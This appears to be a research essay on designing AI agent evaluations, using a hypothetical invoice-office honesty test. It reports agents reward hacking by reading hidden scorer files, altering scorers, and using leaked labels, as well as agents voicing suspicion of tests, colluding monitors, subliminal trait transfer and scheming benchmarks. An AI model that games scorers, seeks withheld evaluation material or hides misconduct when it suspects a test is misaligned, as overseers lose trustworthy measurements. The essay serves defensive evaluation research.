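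*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much common isolation measures would help. Three annotators reviewed each of 456 runs drawn from more than 31,000 public runs on three agent benchmarks. They found reward hacking in 314, meaning that the agent exploited a weakness in the evaluation to raise its score instead of doing the task as intended. This is not a general rate, because the sample includes runs in which someone had deliberately elicited an exploit. The researchers then judged whether each measure alone would have made each of the 419 separate episodes impossible. They counted a task as protected only if the measure stopped every episode of that kind in it.

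| Measure used alone | Share of exposed tasks it would protect |
|---|---|
| Run the scorer in a separate environment that accepts only declared deliverables | 82–95%, for each of four kinds of failure: reading hidden material, altering the scorer's material, passing undeclared files to the scorer, taking the score from an untrusted source |
| Hide the scorer's files until scoring | Most of the same effect on reading hidden material |
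| Run the agent without administrator rights | About half, for reading hidden material and altering the scorer's material |
| Make task files read-only | A third, for altering the scorer's material |
| Restrict low-level system functions | 2% |
| Block outgoing network connections | 2% |

Only the first kind of failure, reading hidden material, counts as leakage in this report. Hiding the files prevents most of it, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that most such leaks came from files present in the agent's environment. Two other problems persisted under every measure: scorers that accept a crash or timeout as a pass, and scorers whose criteria an agent can satisfy without doing the intended task.

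The percentages come from tracing past episodes, and nobody reran the agents with the measures in place. An agent that finds one route closed may try another, so the real reduction could be smaller. Even a separate scoring environment doesn't prevent every leak. Zheng and colleagues mention hidden information in the prompt, on the public web, or in a mailbox or chat database the agent needs for its task.

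The last of these matters most for the invoice office, which is largely a mailbox. If the designer writes an email that refers to "the duplicate we planted", file permissions can't prevent the leak, because the agent is supposed to read its email. Someone has to search the content and read at least a sample of it.

The table seems to recommend against giving agents administrator rights, but Bercovich prefers to give them unrestricted access because struggling with permissions makes a task hard in an uninteresting way. The two views are compatible if the evaluators keep the detector and manifest on a different machine. The agent can then have full rights in the office without being able to read either.

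### Names and paths

Names leak information differently from files, because a name can point to something the agent already knows or can look up. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, faced this problem with ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games in which the agent isn't given the rules and has to work them out by playing. Some of the games are public, so an agent that learned a game's real name might find or remember information about it.

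Rodionov's early test software exposed enough for an agent to recover the name, search the web, or start a second copy of the game in which its moves did not count. Earlier experiments produced one clear case of unintended access to information and one apparent use of a second copy. Rodionov discarded all results from those versions and closed the channels before the main experiments, which ran from 25 June to 15 July 2026:

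| Channel | How Rodionov closed it |
|---|---|
| Name of the game | Removed from files, process arguments, environment variables and server responses |
| Name of the benchmark | Removed from everything the agent can see |
| Internet | No general access or web search; a proxy passes only the connections that the agent's own software needs |
| Second copy of the game | The server rejects it |
| Knowledge from earlier games | A new agent process and a clean workspace for each game |

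The first row lists several places where a search of ordinary files would miss a leak. In the invoice office, the designer may have given every document a neutral name but run the office from a folder called "honesty_eval_03". The agent sees that name whenever it checks its current directory. An environment variable or the arguments of a running program can reveal the same information. The evaluators should therefore examine the office from inside, with the agent's own tools and permissions.

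Rodionov describes these measures as engineering controls, not a security proof. An agent could try to change its own configuration to regain web search, though Rodionov hasn't observed this. Rodionov also instructed the agent in its prompts to leave restarts to the controlling program, but it still occasionally restarted a level, which shows why instructions are a poor substitute for such controls.

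A model can still recognise a game by its appearance after the names are removed. Two of the models, gpt-5.5 and gpt-5.6-sol, came out after the games were public. When gpt-5.6-sol completed every level of the 25 public games, Rodionov claimed only that the public set was saturated, because the study had not tested games unavailable during training. Similarly, a neutral file name will not hide the duplicate invoice from a model trained on many stories about duplicate invoices.

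### Network access

Blocking the network protected only 2% of exposed tasks in Zheng and colleagues' analysis because most of the exploited material was already on the agent's machine. Leaks through the network can still be serious. In a task that required grouping telecom records by customer, one agent submitted groups derived from correct labels that were publicly available online, and it received full marks. Running the scorer in a separate environment did not help because the submitted file looked like any other correct answer.

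The invoice office is fictional, so its answers should not be online unless the evaluators publish them. Its code, brief or detector might be online, though, for example in a public repository from an earlier version of the study. The evaluators can commit to the detector without exposing it by publishing only its hash and keeping the text offline until the runs are over.

Some evidence suggests that agents will look for withheld information. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, reported in August 2026 that the agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked.

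Cutting off the internet may make the accounts office look like a test, because no website will load. The evaluators could instead provide a few simulated sites, such as the bank's and the suppliers', and block everything else, much as Rodionov's proxy allows connections only to named destinations.

### A model that can rewrite the harness

The *harness* is the program that passes prompts and tool results to the agent. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia et al., 2026) trains an agent to repair software while a language model, Claude Opus 4.7, proposes revisions to the agent's harness. Hidden tests determine whether a repair is correct. Claude reads summaries of successful and failed attempts and can change how the harness builds the agent's context. It could therefore raise the success rate by making the agent better at repairs or by writing a harness that shows the agent the tests.

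The starting version of the harness withholds the tests, and an automatic audit rejects any proposal in which it detects an attempt to restore access. In one search with the agent's weights fixed, the audit rejected all six proposals over six rounds for this reason. In the main training run, the researchers inspected the code of the five admitted harnesses and found no access to the hidden tests.

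Chen and colleagues warn that the six-out-of-six result does not estimate how often such attempts happen or succeed in general. It also does not show that both safeguards are necessary, and their inspection of the five admitted harnesses does not rule out other channels. The finding is still a reason to audit any component that can both edit the software between agent and scorer and receive feedback on the agent's success.

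The blinded designer of the invoice office has neither the feedback nor the access that the proposer had. It would gain access if the evaluators also let it maintain the tools, and feedback if they asked it to revise the office until more agents fail. The evaluators would then need to check each revision for new access to the detector, using a program that the designer cannot modify. Chen and colleagues similarly prevent their proposer from changing the training framework.

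### Finding out whether an agent used a leak

A leak in the environment does not spoil every run. In one run of the telecom task in Zheng and colleagues' collection, the agent grouped the customers using only the records it was given, and it received the same score as a run that used the published labels. An evaluator who relies on the score would accept both runs, but discarding both would waste the good evidence from the honest one.

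BenchShield therefore separates two findings: that a task offers a forbidden route, and that an agent took it. The system records events on the computer that hosts the test, such as which files entered the scoring and where the score came from, and combines them with the agent's actions. The researchers tested it on 144 runs from tasks where the files alone could not settle the matter:

| Type of run | Runs | Correct verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
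|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, on a task with no exposed route | 34 | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, on a task with an exposed route | 50 | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Directed exploit | 60 | 50 | 2 | 8 |

The system gave no verdict on 18 runs and was right on 96% of the rest. A language model that saw only the task, the agent's transcript and the result was right 36% of the time. The researchers chose these tasks because judging them required evidence from the run, so neither figure applies to evaluations in general. The gap is still large enough to justify host-side logs. An agent's transcript may show that it opened a folder without showing what the folder contained at that moment.

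Agents usually did legitimate work before they tried an exploit. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76%. A check of the office before the run can find an exposed file, but only a log of the whole run can show whether the agent opened it.

If the evaluators find such a file after a hundred runs, they can use the log to separate the runs in which the agent read it. They should report the omission rate with and without those runs, because agents that search widely may differ in honesty from those that don't, and deleting the affected runs could introduce a new bias.

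To find vulnerable tasks before they go into use, Bercovich suggests that evaluators add details of the tests to the prompt and check whether agents succeed more often than expected. He also suggests a separate trial in which evaluators ask agents to hack the task. He cites an audit of five public terminal benchmarks, which found that agents could demonstrably obtain rewards by hacking in more than 15% of the tasks. For the invoice office, the evaluators could describe the detector to the agent in twenty extra runs. If the omission rate hardly changed, a small leak of the same information would probably have mattered little. If the rate dropped steeply, even an ambiguous file name would be worth fixing.

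### Signs that the world is a test

An agent may work out from the simulated world that it is being tested, even when no file or message contains that fact. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. The information leaks through style and plot. For example, a simulated office might have forty suppliers but a history for only one, emails without a single typing error, or a statement that arrives exactly when it will reveal a mistake.

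No one of these signs needs to be conclusive. If the signs $c_1, \dots, c_n$ occur independently, a reader who weighs them correctly would calculate

$$\frac{P(\text{test} \mid c_1,\dots,c_n)}{P(\text{real} \mid c_1,\dots,c_n)} = \frac{P(\text{test})}{P(\text{real})} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(c_i \mid \text{test})}{P(c_i \mid \text{real})}.$$

Suppose the agent initially puts the odds of a test at 1 to 20, then notices four unusual details, each three times as common in tests as in real offices. Together they multiply the odds by 81, which makes a test about 80% likely. If the designer removes two of the four, the probability falls to 31%. Real details are rarely independent and models don't calculate like this, but the example shows why removing some unusual details helps even when others remain.

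Taraz and colleagues often saw agents state in their reasoning that they were being evaluated. Their company was carefully detailed, with private messages, calendars, past projects and staff outside the team, but its plot had to force a choice between honesty, confidentiality and completing the task. Two employees have the same secret reason to avoid the same man, the only possible replacement is unavailable, staffing closes after half an hour, and the chair keeps asking for reasons. Each restriction is plausible on its own, but together they close off every easy way out, which makes the office look designed. The invoice office has the same problem on a smaller scale, since its plot needs both a mistake and its discovery. Hiding the detector from the designer can't remove these signs, because the brief requires the plot that produces them.

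Bercovich considers AI-written task instructions immediately recognisable because they are wordy, too structured, and seem intended to help the agent succeed. This is the opinion of one experienced reviewer. He recommends writing instructions by hand or heavily editing a model's draft.

There is little evidence on whether agents recognise generated worlds more often than real ones. The closest measurement comes from *OSynth* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic meetings, and it tested an outside judge that read transcripts. The model gpt-5.4 read 50 transcripts of real meetings and 50 synthetic ones, one at a time, and classified each as real or synthetic. It correctly identified all 50 real transcripts but only nine of the synthetic ones (18%). *OSynth* does not treat this as independent proof of realism, because the model called 91 of the 100 transcripts real.

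The judge identified only a low percentage of the synthetic transcripts, but all nine transcripts it labeled synthetic were. Nine transcripts picked at random would all be synthetic only about once in 760 tries, so the judge could evidently detect something in some of them but tended not to apply the label. Human raters who identified synthetic excerpts correctly mentioned agendas spelled out too fully, almost no overlapping speech, and unusually clean changes of topic. Presenting one real and one synthetic example together and asking which is which avoids the judge's bias against the synthetic label. *OSynth* used that format with its human raters, and evaluators could use it to compare the invoice office's emails with real business correspondence.

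An agent inside a world sees far more material than this judge does and acts on it, and it may be more suspicious from the start. Taraz and colleagues cite an incident report by the UK AI Security Institute on agents that acted on the real internet and affected real people. Those agents repeatedly reasoned that they might be in a simulation and explained away the evidence that they were not. So a high rate of suspicion in a generated office doesn't prove that the office looks artificial, unless the same agent is less suspicious in a real one.

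Evaluators can make that comparison by running the same agent, with the same task and tools, in the generated office and in one made from real, anonymised records, and counting how often it voices suspicion in each. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how environments contribute to models' unsanctioned behaviour, provides a way to count. GPT-5 read a random sample of the study's transcripts and answered yes, no or unsure to whether the agent suspected a test or an artificial scenario. The study looked only for unprompted suspicion, since asking the agent directly could make it suspicious.

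This method detects suspicion only when an agent puts it into words. Some developers do not release their models' full reasoning, so a model's count can also be lower simply because less of its reasoning is visible. The count also does not measure how suspicion affected the agent's behaviour. An agent that believes it is being tested may report the double payment because someone is watching, or hide it because no real money is at stake. Evaluators can compare omission rates between runs with and without voiced suspicion, but those runs may differ in other ways. A more careful design varies one sign of a test at a time, for example by giving all forty suppliers a history in half the runs, and checks whether both the suspicion and the omission rate change.

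## Does it matter if designer and evaluated agent are the same model?

Closed folders and clean prompts stop one component from reading another's files, but components that run on the same model still share its habits. Suppose one model writes the invoice office, writes the detector in a separate context, and then works in the office as the evaluated agent. Even if no files pass between the three instances, the designer may guess how the detector works, and the agent may do better than its general ability would predict because its own model wrote the office.

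### A separate context is not a second opinion

Imagine ten plausible rules for the detector. If the detector's author picks rule $r$ with probability $q_r$, and the designer guesses with the same probabilities, the guess is right with probability

$$P(\text{match}) = \sum_r q_r^2 .$$

If ten rules are equally likely, the designer has a 10% chance of guessing the right one. If designer and agent are the same model, and it picks one favourite rule 70% of the time and spreads the rest evenly, the chance is 50%. A designer from another family, with an equally strong preference for a different rule, would be right only about 6% of the time. These probabilities are invented, but they show how a barrier can block every message and still hide very little. Checking the message log would not reveal the problem. The designer may also cause it unintentionally, because if it assumes the usual detector,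 it will tend to write an office in which that detector works.

Software engineers met the same problem decades ago, when they hoped to make critical programs reliable by having separate teams write several versions and taking a vote among their outputs. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and ran each version on a million inputs. Every version was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed.

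The students did not need to copy from each other for this to happen, because some inputs are hard for everybody. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already put this into a formula. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a newly written version fails on input $x$. Two versions written separately by the same process then both fail on a random input with probability

$$E[\theta(x)^2] = (E[\theta(x)])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta(x)).$$

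Suppose each version fails on one input in a thousand, and all the failures fall on the same 1% of inputs, where each version fails a tenth of the time. If failures were independent across versions, two versions would both fail on one input in a million. The formula gives one in ten thousand. Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions written by different processes. The variance then becomes a covariance, which is small if versions from different processes tend to fail on different inputs.

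Two instances of one model produce their work by the same process, so they can overlook the same things. If the model tends to overlook concealment through false statements, the simulated office it designs will offer few opportunities for it, and the detector it writes will not check for it. The results will not reveal this gap. Similarly, a generator and a scorer that run on one model may agree about an ambiguous task only because they misread it in the same way.

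Using a designer from a different model family helps only if that family's habits differ from the evaluated agent's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On four-choice questions, models picking wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors across developers. Switching families therefore gives less independence among the best models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) found similar convergence in open-ended writing, which is closer to a designer's job. Different models often gave strikingly similar answers to prompts with many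 good responses.

### The quantity to estimate

Whether an agent benefits from a world written by its own family is a question about pairs of models. Let $y_{mg}$ be the success rate of model $m$ in worlds written by model $g$:

$$y_{mg} = a_m + b_g + \delta\, s_{mg} + e_{mg}.$$

Here $a_m$ is the ability of model $m$, $b_g$ is how easy $g$'s worlds are for all models, $s_{mg}$ is 1 if $m$ and $g$ belong to the same family and 0 otherwise, and $e_{mg}$ is chance and anything else specific to the pair. The aim is to estimate $\delta$, the extra success of same-family pairs after accounting for $a_m$ and $b_g$.

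Raw scores can hide it completely. Suppose models A and B each write a set of invoice offices, and both then try to reconcile the accounts in all of them:

| | Offices written by A | Offices written by B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A succeeds | 80% | 64% |
| Model B succeeds | 60% | 48% |

Model A leads by 20 points in its own offices, which looks like a large home advantage. But it also leads by 16 points in B's offices, so most of the lead is ability. Model B does worse in its own offices than in A's, because B writes harder ones. The estimate compares the two leads:

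$$\hat\delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(80-60)-(64-48)\right] = 2 \text{ points}.$$

With $n$ independent runs in each of the four cells and success rates near $p$, the standard error of $\hat\delta$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. An experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect about 2.8 times the standard error. At success rates near 50%, that means about 780 runs per cell to detect a five-point effect and about 4,900 to detect a two-point effect. Using more models and designers reduces the number of runs needed per cell, but small experiments will miss all but large effects.

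### Three benchmarks with more than one author

*From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (Yoa, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which models find the flaw in a short text, such as a sentence that contradicts the rest. The same model writes each problem as the teacher, checks it as the orchestrator, and tries to solve it as the student. If the student succeeds, the teacher writes a harder version. GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash, Claude-3.5-Sonnet and LLaMA-3.3-70B each produced 700 problems this way, and twelve models attempted all four sets.

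To look for favouritism, they computed a *bias index* for each set: the average accuracy of models from the author's family minus the average accuracy of all the others. All four published values are close to zero, and they conclude that no family does systematically better on its own problems. However, the published values do not follow from their own definition. Applied to their accuracy table, the formula gives very different results:

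| Author of the set | Published bias index | Same formula, all twelve models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | −0.53 | +13.9 |
| Gemini | −0.24 | −4.8 |
| Claude | +2.00 | −9.1 |
| LLaMA | −0.57 | +4.3 |

Leaving out five models (GPT-3.5-Turbo, Gemini-1.5-Flash, both Claude Haiku models and LLaMA-3.1-8B) reproduces the published figures to within 0.02. The large values in the last column are not evidence of favouritism either. Claude-3.5-Haiku averaged under 20% across the four sets and lowers the Claude family's results wherever it is included, while none of the GPT models was nearly as weak. Because the index leaves out $a_m$, it depends heavily on which models from each family are included.

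A least-squares fit of the equation above to the same table gives a $\delta$ of 0.0 points with a 95% margin of ±3.0 for the seven models, and +1.5 ± 3.8 for all twelve. The conclusion therefore holds only in a weaker form, because an effect below about four or five points could easily have gone unnoticed. These margins are probably too narrow, since the fit treats each entry in the table as independent, and entries for models from one family tend to rise and fall together.

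The procedure aims to keep problems that the author's own model failed, which lowers that model's score and could cancel out a home advantage. Yoa and colleagues also report accuracy on the first, easy version of every problem, before any selection. The same fit to those scores gives a home advantage of +1.3 ± 1.1 points for the seven models and +1.0 ± 1.5 for all twelve. This faintly suggests a home advantage that selection then offset. I would not rely on it much, because only one of the two intervals excludes zero, and most of the seven models' scores on the easy versions lie between 80% and 94%, which leaves little room for differences.

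A variant that gave each role to a different model fits the same explanation. Claude-4-Sonnet wrote the problems, GPT-4o checked them, and Gemini-2.0-Flash was the student, whose failures were used to choose which problems to keep. Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 54.6% on this set, compared with its average of 58.9% on the four original sets. None of the other six models in that comparison had as large a drop.

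*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari et al., 2026) ran a larger test with better controls. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each wrote 684 code-completion tasks from identical prompts. Automatic checks and blinded human review left 1,800 tasks, about 600 from each model, and nine newer models attempted them. A logistic regression then predicted success from the evaluated model, the family of the model that wrote the task, the programming language, the task type, the answer length, and whether the two models shared a developer. The last term measures $\delta$ on a different scale. *DevBench* describes it as small and not statistically significant, but reports neither the coefficient nor its confidence interval.

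In place of the interval, a rough calculation from the sample sizes can show how small an effect the design could detect. The nine models passed about a third of the tasks on average, and three of them came from developers that wrote none of the tasks. If outcomes are otherwise independent, such a design has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about three percentage points. If models from the same family tend to fail the same tasks, the effect would have to be larger to be detected as reliably.

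DevBench also reports that the three sets of tasks rank the models almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.91. Correlations this high could occur even if models had an advantage on their own family's tasks. Starting from the published overall scores, adding four points to every model on its own family's tasks still leaves the lowest correlation at 0.92. The models that wrote the tasks are also all older than the models that attempted them, so the test covers models from the same developer but not a model attempting tasks it wrote itself.

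The benchmark closest to the invoice office is *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), in which agents read images from a simulated user and change records in simulated phone applications. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote its 258 scenarios, and human experts then corrected and verified them. As an agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 48.1% of them, just behind Claude 4.5 Opus at 48.8%. With only one set of scenarios, we cannot tell whether writing them raised Gemini's score. The solvability check may also have helped Claude 4.5 Opus, which attempted each scenario with the expected results in its prompt. Reviewers repaired or removed scenarios when a flaw in them caused it to fail.

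A second author would help to separate these effects, and Ma and colleagues included an ablation of the generator. But a small comparison is imprecise. If two authors each write 100 scenarios and two models are evaluated with success rates near 40%, the 95% margin on $\delta$ is about ±10 points. Rankings are also unreliable at this scale. Among four models, swapping two adjacent ones lowers the rank correlation to 0.80, and such a swap can easily happen by chance.

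Some checks for generator bias do not measure $\delta$. In *TimeSeriesExamAgent*, Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues (2026) had Claude 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 write exam questions about heart recordings. A jury of other models gave both sets similar marks for quality, and the paper concludes from this that the choice of generator introduces no bias. But question sets of similar quality can still favour different models, and detecting this requires comparing how Claude and DeepSeek models score on both sets.

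### When the model writes the detector

The evidence on model-written tests suggests the opposite. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write test suites for small programming problems, then ran the suites on solutions that a much stricter suite had already classified as correct or wrong. The suites rejected most correct solutions, often because the model had computed the wrong expected output. When the researchers discarded every suite that rejected a known correct solution, the remaining suites wrongly rejected at most about 5% of the other correct solutions.

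However, the pool of solutions came from Qwen models, and many of the test authors were also Qwen models. When Chen and colleagues replaced the pool with solutions from other model families, the filtered suites' false rejection rate rose from 1.0% to 6.4% in one arm of the study. They attribute the low original rate partly to the pool's closeness to the test authors.

This comparison fills only one row of the earlier table. It runs the same tests on solutions from two sources, but doesn't show how tests from another model family would treat those solutions. If the new solutions were just more unusual, every author's tests would reject more of them, and the increase would belong to $b_g$, not $\delta$. Running test suites written by a non-Qwen model on both pools would show which term the increase belongs to. Still, a rise of 5.4 points is about the smallest the generator tests could have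 detected, so the two sets of evidence don't contradict each other.

The result matters for the invoice office because a detector is also a test written in advance. A detector written by model A may recognise how A admits a mistake but miss an equally honest admission in another style. If B writes "please recover €8,400 from the supplier, paid in error on the 14th", a detector that searches for the word "duplicate" will flag B for an omission. The scripted runs that test the detector should therefore include honest reports in the styles of several model families.

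### Honesty and sabotage

All three generator benchmarks measure capability. They test whether a model finds the flaw, completes the code or updates the right record. An evaluation of honesty measures what an agent does after it has understood the situation, and there is no good reason to expect the same $\delta$, which could be positive or negative. A designer may write temptations that its own family finds easy to resist, because it has trouble coming up with others. It may also write excuses that are especially persuasive to a model like itself. An agent that recognises its own family's prose may also treat it as further evidence that it is being tested.

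Published studies of this question for honesty or sabotage are hard to find. The closest ones vary which model monitors the agent, rather than which model designs its environment. In *AI Control*, Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues (2023) had one instance of GPT-4 check code in which another instance might have planted a backdoor. They treated collusion between the two as a real possibility and designed countermeasures. Their concern was deliberate cooperation, but two instances can also share habits without intending to.

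There is more evidence on model judges, which affect honesty scores directly. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that model judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, even after controlling for accuracy. Ma and colleagues had judges from three families score the same runs. The rankings hardly changed between judges (correlations of 0.95 to 0.99), and they found no sign that their Claude judge favoured Claude agents.

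In their results, the Qwen judge gave four smaller Qwen agents scores 7 to 12 points higher than the Claude judge did, but this may not be favouritism, because the Qwen judge was more lenient in general. On 100 runs that human experts also labelled, most of them by Claude and GPT agents, the Qwen judge passed 51%, the Claude judge 34% and the experts 44%. Leniency corresponds to $b_g$ here, and only a comparison with the scores of other families' agents can separate it from $\delta$.

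Evaluators could run the missing experiment with the invoice office. Two or more model families would each write a set of offices from the same brief, agents from each family would work in all of them, and one fixed detector, checked by people, would count the omissions. If about 30% of runs end in an omission, a design with two families needs roughly 660 independent runs for each pairing of designer and agent family to detect a five-percentage-point effect. Those runs should cover many offices, because hundreds of runs in a single office would mostly measure how each agent reacts to that office.

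### When generated worlds become training data

The discussion so far has assumed that the agent's weights stay fixed. Developers may also want to reuse the generated worlds for training, as CUA-Gym does from the start. The shared origin of designer and agent can then matter in a different way.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed a model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the model named the owl about 12% of the time before fine-tuning and about 60% afterwards. They also fine-tuned a copy on numbers from a model that earlier training had made misaligned. That copy gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for controls.

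The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student had different base models. The mathematics suggests why. Let both start from the weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's trait correspond to a small change $\Delta$. The student takes one small training step, of size $\eta$, to imitate the teacher's outputs under squared error. To first order, its weights change by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$, where $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

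$$\Delta^\top (\eta J^\top J \Delta) = \eta \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0 .$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. This guarantee doesn't cover a student that starts from other weights, because its $J$ is different. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, so the argument explains the experiments but doesn't prove that every trait will transfer. It does show that the relevant condition is a common starting point, not a common developer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point, did pass traits to each other.

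If a developer fine-tunes the evaluated agent on emails, reports or example solutions written by the office's designer, and the two share a base model, searching that material for suspicious content will not rule out a transferred trait. The numbers in Cloud and colleagues' experiments transferred traits without containing anything suspicious. Reinforcement learning is a less direct route because the agent learns from its own actions and their scores, and the designer's text usually serves only as input. The published experiments involve imitation, so they don't show whether traits can also transfer through environments used for reinforcement learning.

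Running an agent in a generated office without training it is a different case, because its weights do not change. When Cloud and colleagues placed the teacher's outputs in a model's context without training on them, the trait did not appear. The designer's text can still influence the agent during a run, as any other text it reads can.

Training on generated tests also teaches an agent the form of the tests, whether or not it shares a base model with the designer. Gwiazda and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on questions from their system, and its accuracy on separate questions about heart recordings rose from 21.8% to 47.0%. Training only on exams about finance and weather raised it to 39.7%, so most of the gain came from learning the form of the exam, including how to format an answer. An agent trained in generated invoice offices could similarly learn that the supplier's statement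 always reveals a mistake and that someone always checks the closing report. Its good conduct in more offices from the same designer would then be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

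## What does blinding cost, and how could its benefit be measured?

A designer that does not know what an evaluation measures may build a world in which the measured behaviour cannot occur or leaves no trace. This is the most serious objection to blinding, because a lack of detections is easily mistaken for good behaviour. Suppose the designer of the invoice office knows only that it should write the accounts office of a small company. If the designer writes an office in which no supplier bills anything twice, the detector flags nothing because the agent has no mistake to hide. The detector also flags nothing if the designer includes a duplicate invoice but has the agent report to the finance manager in a phone call that the software doesn't record.

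Suppose the evaluators run an agent once in each of 100 such offices. Ten contain a duplicate invoice, the agent pays it in six, and it later opens the document that reveals the mistake in three. It reports all three mistakes. The evaluators have seen no omissions in 100 runs, but only three of those runs gave the agent anything to omit. When an event fails to occur in $n$ independent chances, the highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

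$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

This is 3% for 100 chances and 63% for three, so evaluators should report every omission rate with the number of runs in which the agent knew about its mistake.

### Informed designers have the same trouble

Mismatches of this kind also occur when nobody withholds anything. In *ClawEnvKit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) present a system that turns a plain-language request into a test environment for agents that work with email, calendars and files. One model writes the task, chooses the tools and sets the scoring rules. They call an environment *coherent* if its tools are sufficient for the task and its scoring captures what the task requires. They consider incoherence specific to automated generation, because a human author controls the task, tools and scoring together and naturally avoids it.

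Their scores do little to support that claim. A language-model judge rated coherence from 0 to 1, and 104 generated environments averaged 0.59, against 0.51 for 104 human-written ones. Li and colleagues attribute the lower human score to the judge being unable to see the scoring code of the human-written tasks. This is reasonable, but it means the comparison cannot show which group is more coherent.

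The generated environments all passed the 12 structural checks, so malformed files do not explain the low coherence score. One published example asks the agent to restore a damaged database. The only file supplied is a text file with instructions and details about the database, and the description mentions no actual database. A language-model judge awards half of the completion score. The agent can earn the other half by using five technical terms in its answer and creating an empty file called recovered.db. The designer of this environment also wrote its scoring, so blinding cannot have caused the mismatch.

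*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) found a related weakness in 400 scenarios that test for scheming, the covert pursuit of a goal that conflicts with the user's. The designer models also knew a great deal, because their prompt named the type of misbehaviour, demanded a long-term goal that conflicted with the task, and asked for a list of ways to scheme along with one honest solution. Human raters scored 40 scenarios from 1 to 4. They found the environments very plausible, at 3.83, but gave the solvability of the tasks only 2.70, the lowest score of the eleven aspects.

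Low solvability is a problem because Ruan and colleagues wanted every task to have an honest solution, to rule out impossible tasks as the cause of scheming. An agent that cannot correct a payment with the tools provided may alter the ledger because it has no other way to make the accounts balance. Telling the designer about the misbehaviour did not prevent low solvability.

Ruan and colleagues made sure the misbehaviour could occur by keeping a scenario only if their own detector flagged at least one trial run in it. But this selects scenarios that suit the detector. They also compared the detector with human labels and report accuracy and precision of 83.03% each, with no missed cases. Precision is the share of flagged runs that the humans also judged to be scheming. If the detector missed nothing, these two figures can be equal only if it flagged every run in the sample. The comparison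 therefore provides no evidence that the detector recognises an honest run in these scenarios.

The invoice office's evaluators can guard against empty worlds without revealing the detector. They list the events that must be possible, such as paying both invoices, opening the supplier's statement and reporting the mistake. The validation program carries out each one and checks that it leaves an entry in the record. ClawEnvKit similarly divides the user's request into actions, objects and constraints, and rejects an environment that lacks any of them.

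Discarding failed drafts is cheap if a model wrote them. ClawEnvKit produced 1,040 environments for about $80 in model calls, just under 8 cents each. If 80% of drafts by informed designers passed validation, compared with 50% by blinded designers, producing 40 usable offices would take informed designers 50 drafts and blinded designers 80. The extra 30 drafts would cost about $2.30, but if an expert had to spend half an hour reading every draft, they would also add 15 hours of work. Human review is probably the main cost of blinding, so the automatic checks should come first.

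### What an informed designer does better

Supporters of informed design can cite work on Petri, an automated auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, plays the user and makes up the files and tool results that the target model receives. By default, the auditor starts from a short idea and improvises the rest, so it has to keep an imaginary company consistent while deciding how to probe the target.

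A pipeline for Petri prepares this world beforehand. Several models propose workplaces that offer an opportunity for sabotage. Another model turns each proposal into a one- or two-page story that lists possible ways to scheme, and then into a *blueprint*. The blueprint specifies the files, tools, target's instructions and auditor's role. Other models review the story and the blueprint.

The developers audited Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview for code sabotage five times with a blueprint and five times without in each of 16 scenarios, or 160 audits in total. They found no clear case of sabotage either way, but the blueprints made the audits more consistent. All five repetitions with a blueprint had identical folders and similar file contents, while the repetitions without one were more like five different audits on the same subject.

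The developers also had the subjective impression that the blueprint audits were more realistic. The target's output expressed suspicion of a test in three audits without a blueprint and in none with one. If the three cases were distributed at random among the 160 audits, the chance that all three would be in the group without blueprints is about one in eight.

This is better evidence for preparing a world in advance than for telling its designer everything. The auditor without a blueprint still received a summary of one, so both versions knew about the sabotage. The blueprint's author also had no exact detector to build around, because no single action counted as sabotage in these scenarios, and models and people had to read the transcripts to identify it. A designer that knew which events had to be possible, but nothing about the scoring, could have written much the same blueprint.

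Gerson and Aditya make a stronger case for informed design in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. They draw five principles from more than 20 environments they built to investigate why a model misbehaved. The behaviour should have several plausible causes and not follow from a well-known tendency of the model. The user's wishes should be clear, nothing in the environment should push the model towards the behaviour, and the setting should be realistic.

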